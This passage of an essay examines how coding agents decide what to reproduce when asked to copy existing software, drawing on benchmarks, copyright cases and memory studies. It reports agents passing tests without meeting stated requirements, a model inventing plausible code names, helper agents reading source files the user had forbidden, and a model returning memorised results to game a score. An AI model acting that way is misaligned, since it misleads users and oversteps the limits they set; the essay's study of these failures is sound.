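Each final figure is the row's product divided by the sum of all the products, 0.0245. The Game Boy row goes from the least likely to clearly the most likely. The 14% covers people who would prefer today's rules and mention the Game Boy only because they first played Tetris on it. The NES row keeps a small share because people mix up the consoles.

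The agent has to choose details, so for each detail it can add up the probabilities of the table rows that agree on it. The chance that the user wants a hold button drops from 75% to 16%, and the chance that they want an 18-row grid rises from 10% to 82%. The grid is ten columns wide in every row of the table, so the agent can choose the width without knowing the version.

The same calculation shows how much to infer when a user doesn't name a version. If the user writes only "make me Tetris", the chance that they want the Game Boy rules falls from 10% to about 8%. The drop is small because, on these figures, four out of five people who want those rules would not say so. If four out of five did say so, the chance would fall to about 2%. Grice's inference from silence is therefore only as strong as people's habit of mentioning exceptions, and people who have played only one version may not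 realise that theirs is an exception.

An obvious complaint is that these probabilities are invented. Nobody has counted how many people who ask for Tetris grew up with a Game Boy, or how many of them would mention it. A model can produce such figures on request, and writing them to the nearest percent makes them look like measurements.

The complaint is fair, but the agent often needs only the top-ranked option to choose a default, and that option can stay the same despite large errors in the numbers. If we halve the Game Boy's prior to 5% and raise the other priors in proportion, its probability after the cue is still 68%. With the original priors, it stays ahead of the next row as long as people who want the Game Boy rules are more than three and a half times as likely to mention the console as people who want a modern game to play. The table assumes they are 20 times as likely.

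Some priors also have data behind them. The Game Boy game came in two versions. The earlier one has different music, and players advance through its levels more slowly. According to the Hard Drop wiki, there were around 10,000 cartridges of that version, all in Japan, compared with 30 million copies of the game worldwide, so an agent with no other clue can safely ignore it.

A ranking is less useful when the leading options are close or when one mistake would be much worse than another. The agent then also needs rough probabilities, partly to decide whether to ask the user. With no cue, the table lists the coding exercise at 40% and the ordinary game at 35%, but these numbers are invented and too close for their order to be reliable. Both rows use modern rules, however, so the agent can choose the rules with some confidence while it is still unsure whether the user wants to study the code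 or play the game.

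## Which behaviours of the original a copy should keep

Suppose the agent has settled on the Game Boy edition of Tetris. Its grid has 18 rows because that is how many 8-pixel squares fit on the console's screen, and a fault in its code makes L pieces rarer than most. Someone who played it for years would probably notice if a copy had 20 rows, but not if it had a fair share of L pieces. The 18-row grid is therefore a requirement for this user, while the shortage of L pieces is *incidental behaviour*, something the original does that the request does not require a copy to do. An agent can observe both by running the game, but that won't tell it which one the user needs.

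### Tested, required and incidental behaviour

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, gives a useful formal account of this distinction. A benchmark typically gives an agent a written task and counts the result as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. *TESTJACK* examines how often a solution passes the tests without doing what the task requires, so it first defines what a task requires.

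Each task in their audit has a prompt *P*, a set of tests *T*, and a reference solution *G*, which is a working program that the benchmark supplies as a correct answer. If B(*X*) stands for the behaviour that *X* pins down, then a well-made task satisfies

B(*T*) ⊆ B(*P*) ⊆ B(*G*)

The tests check only some of the behaviour the prompt requires, so a solution can pass every test and still lack behaviour that is in B(*P*) but outside B(*T*). The reference solution does everything the prompt requires, but it also includes incidental behaviour, in B(*G*) but outside B(*P*), that its author chose where the prompt left a choice.

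In a reference request, the original takes the place of the reference solution. For the four Minesweeper games, the tests were whatever the tester tried while playing. The original has a rare fault that keeps its clock running after a win. This behaviour is incidental, since no sensible reading of the request requires a copy to have it.

A request can require behaviour that the original lacks. For example, a user who wants Minesweeper on a phone needs touch controls, which the Windows game never had. Tests can also check for more than the user requested, as some benchmarks do when they compare a copy's output with the original's character by character. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both problems but treat them as faults in the task, which an audit of solutions cannot fix. The first problem is routine when users ask for a copy, because they often want the original with something added.

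The audit uses two AI agents. One breaks the prompt into separate requirements, looks for those the official tests miss, and writes a new test wherever it suspects the solution is wrong. The new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the solution under audit fails it. The other agent then compares the test with the prompt, ignoring the reference solution, and rejects the test if it demands something the prompt does not. This step removes tests of incidental behaviour, so that the audit does not penalise solutions merely for differing from the reference.

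The remaining tests concern behaviour that the prompt either states or arguably implies, and the authors sort it by a simple count. A model *skips* a requirement *q* if most of its otherwise passing solutions fail the test for *q*. Then

ρ(*q*) = models that skip *q* / models with passing solutions

| Class | How the audit identifies it | Does a failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, explicit | A clause in the prompt states it | Yes |
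| Necessary, implicit | No clause states it, and ρ(*q*) is at most ½ | Yes |
| Ambiguous | No clause states it, and ρ(*q*) is above ½ | No |
| Incidental | The prompt does not require it | No, the reviewing agent has rejected the test |

The authors reason that if most models implement a behaviour without being told to, a reader can infer it from the prompt. They count models rather than solutions so that one model with many runs can't determine the result.

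In one ambiguous case, a monitoring tool reports a recovery after two successful checks in a row. The prompt does not specify whether the report should give the current streak as 2, or as 0 because the counter has just reset. The reference solution reports 0, but all seven audited solutions reported 2, and either answer makes sense. In another task, all 30 solutions differed from the reference on whether an empty log with automatic scrolling switched off counts as "following" its end. Such gaps are common even in careful prompts. In DeepSWE, a benchmark with every task written from scratch, 29 of 113 tasks had at least one ambiguous requirement.

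Yao and colleagues warn that many models can skip a requirement even when it is clear. Training that rewards a model for passing tests gives it no credit for untested behaviour, and the software that runs an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. Models may also misread the requirement in the same way.

In the Ars Technica Minesweeper test, two of the three agents whose games had tiles left out chording. That would make ρ two-thirds and chording ambiguous, although the tester called its absence unacceptable. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid marking a model down for failing to guess, but a much weaker way to find out what a user needs, because it polls models rather than Minesweeper players, who know whether chording matters.

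The audit covered 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. By its count, 1,545 of them (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. Removing those lowers the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected solution was supposed to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album. The agent wrote code that found the images and added a field for them, but never created the database column to store them, which the prompt explicitly requested. The official test checked only that a folder scan picked up "cover.jpg".

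The proportion ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real changes to Python projects, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 solutions had passed. On DeepSWE it was 43.5%. These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-5.5, which ran the audit. A version of the audit that reused each new test on every solution to the same task rejected many more solutions, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. The authors attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, also now have successors. The 34.4% figure is good evidence that passing a fixed set of tests does not show that a program does what someone asked for. But because it combines stated and implied requirements, it does not measure how often agents miss the implied ones.

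### The case for copying by default

When an agent can't tell whether the user needs a behaviour, it could copy the original anyway. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. By naming the original, the user made it the standard for the copy.
2. The original's features record what people wanted, since its makers kept what users liked and changed what they did not.
3. This user wants roughly what those people wanted.
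4. Leaving out something the user wants does more harm than including something they do not.

A request for "a copy of Tetris" calls for a closer match to the original than a request for "something like Tetris". The claim that the original's features reflect what people want needs more support, and research on robots provides some of it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase that stands in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she does care.

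Their algorithm makes this inference by simulating the past. Let *s*₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room, and let θ be a list of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature of it, such as broken vases. For any θ, the algorithm works out how likely Alice was to leave the room as it is:

p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, *s*₀ | θ)

The sum runs over every sequence of actions that could have led to *s*₀. The algorithm chooses the θ that best explains the room, allowing for some prior expectations about θ, and adds the result to the explicit instruction:

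θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ θ(instruction)

The number λ sets how much weight the instruction gets relative to the evidence from the room. In small simulated worlds, the robot reached the door without breaking the vase, and it picked apples because some were already in a basket. These were proofs of concept, in which the robot knew exactly how its world worked and the researchers had chosen the features by hand.

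Like that room, a program that people have used for years holds evidence of what they want. Chording has been in every Windows release of Minesweeper since 1990, even though Microsoft changed the Beginner board, the first click and the timer. Microsoft had several chances to remove it, so its survival is some evidence that players value it. Shah and colleagues similarly found that the longer a vase has stayed whole, the stronger the evidence that Alice wanted it whole.

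The limits they report also apply here. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase being intact, and broke it. Minesweeper's clock fault is similar. It stayed in the code, but so few players ever encountered it that its survival is not evidence of whether they liked it.

The algorithm also misses anything people value that human action did not produce. The paper's example is oxygen in the air. The software equivalent might be that Minesweeper opened at once, without a login. People may well have liked that, but in 1990 it was hardly a decision anyone made, so an agent that looks only for designed features would overlook it.

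Software also differs from the room because Alice both arranged the room and gave the instruction, while a user who asks for a copy of a program usually had no part in designing the original. Its makers designed it under constraints of their own.

Old technology was one such constraint. In *Patterns of Legacy Displacement*, Cartwright, Horn and Lewis (2024) describe an airline whose staff checked passengers in on text-only terminals. The system forced them through the steps in a fixed order, so correcting a mistake meant starting again. Connecting flights had a separate procedure because the airline had added them later. If a passenger did not mention a connection, staff printed the wrong baggage tags before the system flagged it. A faithful copy would reproduce all of these behaviours, even though nobody at the check-in desk ever wanted them.

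A copy may need to keep a limit that the old machine imposed, so the agent has to know whether people came to rely on it. The Game Boy's screen probably explains the 18-row grid, but players then learned to play on 18 rows. The airline's staff, by contrast, worked around their system's restrictions and would have been glad to lose them.

Some features exist to benefit the seller. Trello's free plan limits the number of boards in a workspace, and many free games interrupt play with adverts. A team that asks for a Trello clone may want to escape the board limit, in which case copying it would defeat the purpose of the request. But users may also want a feature that was designed to make money. An arcade game gives the player only a few lives partly to get people to pay for more games, yet someone who wants the arcade version at home would be disappointed by unlimited lives.

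Features that nobody uses count against the remaining premises, that this user wants what earlier users wanted and that it is safer to include too much. Thoughtworks' *Legacy migration feature parity* (2019) advises companies that replace old systems not to aim for *feature parity*, meaning a new system that does everything the old one did. According to the consultancy, old systems have often accumulated features, half of which go unused. That figure comes from a 2014 report by the Standish Group, another consultancy, and Thoughtworks does not explain how it was measured. An average is also a poor guide to any individual feature, since a feature that few people use may be essential to them.

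Cartwright and colleagues, who also work at Thoughtworks, list feature parity, along with leadership and working practices, among the causes of failure at an organisation that had attempted a series of replacements, each lasting three to five years. Business leaders had thought parity was the low-risk option, but agreeing on what the old system did took a huge effort, and the plan then required everyone to switch to the new system at once. This account comes from consultants who sell such projects. Thoughtworks' own warning about parity no longer appears in the current edition of its list of recommendations, though that list does not repeat every older entry.

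Coding agents weaken part of this case. If an agent can run the old system and build a copy in days, parity takes much less work than it did in 2019. But a copy of the airline's check-in would still print the wrong tags, however little work it took. Extra features also take up screen space and have to be maintained.

The experience of DNV's surveyors, who missed the red marks on their old checklists, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In both cases, the developers knew what the old system did but not how people used it. Cartwright and colleagues recommend asking the users, partly to find the spreadsheets and private databases they keep because the official system falls short. At one company, staff ordered stock through a database on a manager's own computer and moved data in and out of the main system a few times a week. They needed a system that made these transfers unnecessary, but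 an agent that saw only the import and export buttons would copy the buttons.

Copying by default is reasonable for behaviour that users regularly encounter and could have complained about. The case for copying is much weaker when old hardware forced the behaviour on everyone, when the behaviour benefits the seller, or when hardly anyone has encountered it.

### When a bug is worth copying

People who maintain large systems have learned to be careful about removing bugs, because other programs may depend on them. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, found that even the simplest change to shared code could break some distant program that relied on a detail nobody had promised to keep. A colleague named the observation *Hyrum's law*: once enough people use a system, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. If a function has always returned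 its results quickly, for instance, some program will stop working when the function slows down.

Taken literally, the law leaves nothing incidental. But it depends on the number of users. If each user has a probability *p* of relying on some quirk, and they are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* users relies on it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance is 0.2% for a team of 20, 63% for 10,000 users, and almost 100% for a million. Google's shared code is at the high end of this range, and a Minesweeper copy for one person is at the low end. Nothing depends on a new copy when it is first finished, so the agent needs to consider only what will move over from the original.

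#### A date that never existed

A copy may have to keep a mistake in the original if people need to move files between the two programs. Excel stores each date as a number that counts days from 1 January 1900, and the count includes 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the mistake to Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet whose programmers found it simpler to treat 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft copied the mistake on purpose so that both programs would use the same numbers for dates and people could move worksheets between them.

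Correcting the error now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. The only problem with leaving it in place is that Excel gives the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900, and Microsoft judges that few users need those. PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* reports that Microsoft will never fix it.

Other programs found a better compromise. According to Microsoft's guide to Excel 2000, the programming language Visual Basic uses the same date numbers as Excel except in January and February 1900, where they differ by one:

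| Date | Excel | Visual Basic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1900 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 February 1900 | 59 | 60 |
| 29 February 1900 (no such day) | 60 | none |
| 1 March 1900 | 61 | 61 |

Starting the count a day earlier removes the need for Excel's false leap day, 29 February 1900, without changing the number of any later date. Calc, the spreadsheet in the free office suite LibreOffice, also differs from Excel for dates before 1 March 1900. Existing files depend on the numbers, but hardly any depend on the false day, so a copy can correct the mistake as long as it keeps the numbers.

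Excel for the Macintosh once avoided the problem by counting dates from 1904. According to Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel*, it now uses the 1900 system by default. Mac workbooks therefore use the same date numbering as everyone else's, including its flaw.

#### A level nobody can finish

The arcade game Pac-Man stores the level number in a single byte, which can hold only 256 values. On level 256, the routine that draws a row of fruit at the bottom of the screen goes wrong and covers the right half of the maze with stray symbols. Not enough dots remain for the player to finish the level, so the game effectively ends there.

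No file or program depends on the fault at level 256 of *Pac-Man*, but some players do. Those who compete for the maximum score of 3,333,360 treat that level as the end of the game, and their scores would be impossible to compare if a copy continued to level 257. Most people will never get near level 256. An agent should keep the fault if the user is chasing records, but can leave it out of a game for a child. In 2015 the publisher released *Pac-Man 256*, a new game built around the fault, and anyone who asks for a copy of that game will expect it.

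#### Web pages full of mistakes

Web browsers are the extreme case. Authors have always written pages with errors, such as ending bold text before the italic text that began inside it. Early browsers displayed such pages anyway, and each repaired them in its own way. Authors checked their pages in a browser, so they had no reason to correct a mistake that did not show. A new browser that followed the official rules strictly would have failed on a large part of the web, so its makers had to work out how rival browsers recovered from each error.

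In 2004 several browser makers founded WHATWG, whose HTML standard now specifies, step by step, how a browser must repair a faulty page. The standard still classes misplaced tags as authoring errors, but browsers have to handle them because nobody could correct every existing page. Incidental behaviour in a few browsers therefore became an explicit requirement for all of them.

#### What decides it

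Each of these bugs matters because something outside the program relies on it: worksheets, players' records, or other people's pages. So the agent should find out what relies on the bug, and whether the user will use it with the copy. A company with ten years of worksheets needs its Excel replacement to use the same date numbers as Excel, but a student who asks for a small spreadsheet as an exercise doesn't, and would learn more from correct dates.

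It also helps to check whether the copy can support whatever relies on the bug without reproducing the bug itself, as Visual Basic did with dates. An agent could often do this by converting each of the user's old files when it is first opened, though that does not work if colleagues will keep sending files in the old format.

A user's habits are harder to detect than their files. A serious player of the old Windows Minesweeper may have learned, perhaps without knowing why, to avoid the top left corner, where the game tends to put a mine it has moved from the first click. The agent should copy Microsoft's method for such a player. Either method will do for anyone else, but keeping a quirk is safer when it is easy to copy and does no harm.

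### What copyright law allows

Even when the user wants a behaviour and the agent can reproduce it, the original's owner may have a legal right to prevent the copy. The leading American case on games concerns Tetris. In 2009 a small company, Xio Interactive, released an iPhone game called Mino. Xio admitted deliberately copying Tetris, but said it had researched the law and taken only the rules and functions, which nobody owns.

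Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. In *Tetris Holding, LLC et al v. Xio Interactive*, Judge Freda Wolfson (2012) agreed that anyone could use the rules of Tetris, but she ruled against Xio because it had also copied the way Tetris presents them.

Xio argued that a feature connected with how a game works cannot be protected expression. Wolfson replied that nearly everything in a game is connected with how it works, so that principle would leave almost nothing to protect. In her view, expression loses protection only when there are few or no other ways to express the same idea, or when it is standard for the subject. A golf game needs clubs and sand traps, but Tetris has no real-world counterpart. Xio's own expert had conceded that a designer could make the pieces in almost unlimited ways.

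| Free to copy | Protected expression |
|---|---|
| Pieces made of square blocks fall and pile up | The design of the seven pieces, including their bright colours |
| The player turns them to fit | The way they move and turn on the screen |
| The board is limited in size | A board exactly 10 squares by 20 |
| Full rows disappear and earn points | The preview of the next piece, and the "ghost" that marks where a piece will land |
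| The game ends when the pile reaches the top | The blocks that fill the board when the game ends |

Wolfson added that smaller items, such as the size of the board, might not be infringement on their own, but the wholesale copying of the game's look troubled her. She also found that Xio had infringed Tetris's *trade dress*, the distinctive appearance by which buyers recognise a product. Xio's research was no defence, because Xio had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

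This is awkward for reference requests, because players would call the seven pieces and the ten-column board part of how Tetris plays. Wolfson suggested that Xio could have used a board 15 squares high and 8 wide, but a user who asked for Tetris would notice the change at once. She also pointed to *Dr. Mario*, a Nintendo game that applies similar rules to coloured pills and viruses. It avoids the legal problem by being a different game, so it suits a user who wants "something like Tetris" but not one who wants a copy.

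The purpose of a copy also matters in law. *Fair use*, the main American exception to copyright, depends partly on whether a use is commercial or educational, so a student's exercise is more likely to qualify than an app for sale. Xio was selling its game and had copied too much of Tetris for the exception to apply.

The decision came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. Later in 2012, a federal judge in Washington State took a similar view in a dispute over the puzzle game *Triple Town*, and the parties then settled.

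Courts have been more lenient when people rely on what was copied. In 1995 an appeal court allowed Borland to copy the menu commands of Lotus 1-2-3, so customers could switch to Borland's spreadsheet without learning new commands or rewriting their automated routines. The court compared the menus to the buttons on a video recorder. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place. Wolfson read that decision narrowly and said it did not help Xio. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java, which it had copied so that programmers could apply skills they already had.

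A Trello clone that keeps the lists and cards but has its own visual design carries less legal risk than an exact visual copy of Tetris. If the user plans to sell the copy, the agent should explain this risk before starting work, because changing the pieces and board of Tetris afterwards means designing a different game.

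## What a model fills in from memory

Once an agent has settled which version the user means and which behaviours to keep, it usually fills in most of the details from memory. For a famous program, its training data may include the manual, fan wikis, hundreds of amateur copies and sometimes the source code. That is enough to write a playable Tetris in minutes, but some of the details will be facts about the original and others will be guesses, and a reader can't tell which are which from the code.

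### Recall and guesswork

Suppose the user wants Game Boy Tetris. A model that has learned about that edition and connects it with the request will write a grid of 18 rows, which is *recall*. Otherwise, it will probably write 20, because most Tetris games have 20 rows. That is a *genre guess*, a choice based on what programs of this kind usually do. In either case the model will make the grid ten columns wide, which is the usual width, so the code won't show whether the width was recalled or guessed.

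A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and a value typical of the genre can be just as likely as one remembered from the original. The program needs some number of rows. A person who was unsure of the number might say so, but a line of code that sets it to 20 shows no sign of doubt.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard describes an answer that mixed recall with guesswork. He maintains chardet, a Python library that detects a file's character encoding. He asked Claude to describe the library's internals in as much detail as it could, without searching the web, and checked the answer against the code. Claude got the overall design largely right, but it left out three detectors, got a formula wrong, and invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that the real code only numbers. They fit the real names (START, ERROR and ITS_ME) so well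 that a programmer who didn't know the library would have no reason to doubt them.

Blanchard had a reason to stress the errors, because he was defending his rewrite of chardet against the charge that Claude had copied the old code. But he published the full answer so others could check it. The programmer Simon Willison says Claude very likely trained on chardet, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

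*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how much models recall about games. The researchers wrote 100 short questions about each of four Pokémon games, covering what a player must know to progress, such as which item identifies the ghosts in a tower. Two of the games, Red and Crystal, are official, and fans have documented them for decades. The other two, Brown and Prism, are fan-made modifications of the official games, and far less has been written about them. The models answered without web search, and the researchers marked the answers by hand.

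| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

All four games have similar controls, vocabulary and kinds of obstacle. If general knowledge of Pokémon were enough to answer the questions, the models would have done much better on the fan-made games, Brown and Prism, so their scores on the official games must come mostly from recall. Some of the right answers about the fan-made games were probably guesses. For example, a model could guess the answer to one question, that the player must collect firewood to light a fireplace.

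The researchers also had an agent play the games. On the first screen of Red, it planned to walk out of town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, whom it had not yet met. In Brown, it searched the houses of the starting town, a reasonable guess for anyone used to the official games. But the first Pokémon was in the next town, and the agent never went there.

These questions concern story and routes, so the scores do not measure how well models recall timings or menu behaviour. Answering a direct question is also easier than remembering to use the same fact while writing a program.

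### Why a copy may come out average

Many amateur versions of Minesweeper presumably lack chording, and casual descriptions of the game can omit it. A model that learned from all of these might reproduce an "average clone" without the details found only in the original and careful imitations. That would explain why two of the three working games in the Ars Technica test lacked chording.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a mechanism that could produce this. They trained language models on artificial statements that came in two groups. Statements in both groups shared most of their wording but had different correct endings, and one group was more common than the other. The models often gave the common ending where the rare one was correct. If *P* is how many times as common the first group is, the relative error rate *R* followed

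R(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*₀)

where α and *P*₀ are constants. *R* is how often a model gives the common ending to a rare statement, divided by how often it completes the common statements correctly. Errors also increased when the words that distinguished the rare statement made up a smaller part of it. In a long request for Tetris, "NES" is only one word, and it competes with everything the model has read about other editions.

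This is still a conjecture for copies of software. Zhang and colleagues did not test programs, and the largest models they used had 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. A simpler possible explanation for the missing chording is that the agents knew about it but left it out because the prompt didn't ask for it.

A developer could check whether the model can recall a missing feature by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether Windows Minesweeper has chording. If it describes chording correctly, telling the agent to list the original's features before it writes any code might be enough to fix the problem. A fuller test would count how many public clones have each feature and see whether models tend to omit the features that clones often lack.

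### Meeting requirements that nobody stated

Models also satisfy many unstated requirements when there is no original to remember. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do so when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts and AI judges then checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B against all 20.

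Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions. Conditional rules make up much of what a copy of a program needs, such as what happens when a piece is rotated into a wall or the first click lands on a mine. Guesses based on genre are therefore likely to be weakest on the details that distinguish one edition from another.

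The guesses were also unstable. Accuracy on a withheld requirement varied more than twice as much as accuracy on a stated one, depending on what else was in the prompt. When the researchers replaced a model with a later version of itself, 5.9% of withheld requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A user who was happy with a model's defaults could therefore get a different product from the same request after an update.

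The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 at once. Naming a program that the model knows well may help avoid this drop, since the name replaces a long list, but the study did not test that.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. The 41.1% may be too high, because GPT-4o proposed many of the requirements before human annotators chose among them, and a model is likely to meet requirements that a model would think of.

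### Rebuilding a tool from its abstract

A more recent experiment gave agents a named original and varied how much they could read about it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to rebuild three AI tools used in biology. ProteinMPNN designs protein sequences, RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures, and the third, which is unnamed, designs molecules and has never had public code. Agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Each agent tried each tool three times in each condition, for a total of 72 attempts.

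The study defines fidelity as the copy's score on one performance measure, as a percentage of the original's score. A figure above 100% means only that the copy did better on that measure.

| Tool | Mean fidelity, abstract only | Mean fidelity, full paper | Attempts with clear signs of recall | Attempts with suggestive signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | 7 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
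| Molecule designer | 100.9% | 99.8% | 0 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| RFdiffusion3, without GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.2% | 13.7% | 0 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

The last row leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol because it returned known protein structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. It scored about 100% but failed the task.

A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the record of each attempt and looked for signs of recall, meaning details of the original that the agent had not received. The researchers also measured the share of each agent's code that matched the published code in identical runs of at least 25 tokens (units of code such as names and brackets). The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 working from the ProteinMPNN abstract. All other averages were at most 2.7%, and those for RFdiffusion3 were at most 0.3%.

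Claude Opus 5 also had the best ProteinMPNN score from the abstract, 101.0%, and memory probably helped. But a capable agent can evidently rebuild some tools without it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82.1% from the same abstract with no signs of recall and no overlapping code, while Qwen3.8 averaged only 67.9% despite suggestive signs of recall in two of its three attempts. All four agents matched the molecule designer from its abstract alone. Its code was never published, so they cannot have memorised it, although they may have seen the paper in training.

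Neither measure of recall is precise. The judge flagged more attempts when agents had the full paper (14 of 36) than when they had the abstract (10 of 36), so it may sometimes have mistaken a detail from the paper for a memory. The overlap count misses anything an agent remembered but wrote in its own way. The scoring is also more lenient than a user would be. It counts any design that performs well as a success, but someone who asks for a Trello clone would notice if it organised work in a different way, even if it worked equally well.

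### Telling recall from inference

A right answer is better evidence of recall when a guess would probably have been wrong. Suppose a model recalls a fraction *r* of some set of details and guesses the rest, and a fraction *g* of its guesses are right. Its overall accuracy is then

*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, so *r* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Claude Opus 5 answered 95% of the questions about the official Pokémon games correctly and 12% of those about the fan-made ones. If we treat the 12% as its success rate at guessing, it recalled about 94% of the official facts. But if the questions were about ordinary Tetris details, which guessing from the genre gets right 90% of the time, a model could score the same 95% by recalling only half of them and guessing the rest. A good test therefore uses details that contradict the genre's norm, such as the 18 rows in Game Boy Tetris or the mine that Windows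 Minesweeper moves to the top left corner.

Disguising a familiar game doesn't always stop a model from recognising it by its rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) removed the name from tic-tac-toe and replaced X and O with B and W, but summaries of the models' reasoning often named the game anyway.

Changing the rules works better, because a model that relies on memory will then get them wrong. *Spec2Game* (2026) includes ten versions of each of its games, such as a version of Snake in which the snake passes through walls instead of dying. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. Those models are now old, but the method would suit reference requests well. A tester could change one rule in a working Minesweeper, let an agent play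 it, and check whether the agent's copy follows the changed rule or the usual one.

A program released after a model's training ended is another good test of what the model fills in from memory. There was little sign that models recalled RFdiffusion3, which dates from September 2025, three years after ProteinMPNN. But it is also the most complex of the three tools, so we can't tell how much the lack of memory contributed to the poor results. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, screens for memorization directly.

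Agreement among models is weak evidence of where a detail came from, because models that learned from the same web pages could all be recalling it. The *TESTJACK* audit relied on such agreement to decide what a prompt implies.

Agents fill in a great deal that they have not seen. *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had agents play 100 open-source games and rebuild them without seeing the source code. The best system, using GPT-6 Astra, saw at most 28% of the gameplay that the hidden scoring covered, yet its copies earned 56% of the gameplay points. At least about half of those points were therefore for behaviour it had never seen. It may have guessed that behaviour, or remembered it from the games' public code. Across all the systems, copies earned a smaller share of the points on rules that involve specific numbers (36.5%, against 41.9% for other rules), and more often got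 those rules wrong outright.

### Looking the detail up

An agent with web access can check what it remembers. Manuals describe what the makers intended, and fan wikis often give exact figures and list the differences between editions. Videos show movement and timing that text rarely captures. For example, an agent could use a recording of NES Tetris to count the frames before a held direction repeats.

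Each kind of source has its faults. For Minesweeper, Microsoft's help file was misleading about how to win, and two fan sites disagreed on a date. A video shows only what happened in one session. The agent also has to check that a source describes the right edition, because an accurate account of modern Tetris would introduce errors into a copy of the Game Boy game.

Some developers supply the documentation themselves. *PlayTrain* (2026), a system for generating games on which to train other AI models, fetches a description of the original game and adds it to the prompt, or in some cases includes the original's source code. Extra reading may not always help much. In ReproBAIT, giving agents the full paper raised mean fidelity by 7.7 points on ProteinMPNN but made no real difference on the molecule designer. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that the paper may even have led agents to follow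 the original too closely for the time they had. But their agents could reach a good score in many ways, whereas an agent copying a game can't use skill to work out how many frames Nintendo chose. Looking things up should help most with numbers, exceptions and details specific to one edition.

An agent may also read more than the user wants. Blanchard told Claude not to look at chardet's existing code because he wanted to release the new version under a different licence. Two days after Claude finished the main part of the program, helper agents it had started were checking how some old settings worked. One read the online documentation, but the helpers also fetched two of the old source files and read them in full, without being told to. A user who needs an independent copy, for the legal reasons that arose with Tetris, should block the agent's access to the source as well as telling it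 not to look.

The agent should look a detail up instead of asking the user when the detail is a fact about the original, the edition is settled, and reliable sources agree. Hardly anyone who played Game Boy Tetris could say how many frames passed before a held button repeated, so asking would waste their time. But the agent can't look up which edition the user played, or whether a team wants to keep Trello's limit on boards. If the sources disagree and the agent can run the original, it should do that before asking the user, whose memory may be no better than its own.

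## Learning the details by running the original

When sources disagree about a program, or nobody has written a detail down, the agent can run the program to find out. *Black-box observation* means learning what a program does by running it, without seeing its source code. The agent supplies an input, such as a click or a typed command, and records the result. For example, it can turn a piece against the wall in Game Boy Tetris to see what happens.

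### From a few runs to a rule

One run shows what the program did with one set of inputs. To copy the program, the agent needs a rule that also covers inputs it has not tried.

To learn how Minesweeper's mine counter works, the agent places one flag on a Beginner board, then two, then three, changing nothing else. The counter shows 9, 8 and 7, which fits the rule that it shows the mines minus the flags. If all three flags happen to be on mines, the readings also fit the rule that only correct flags count. The agent therefore needs to try a case where the two rules predict different readings, such as placing a flag on a square it can deduce is safe from the numbers.

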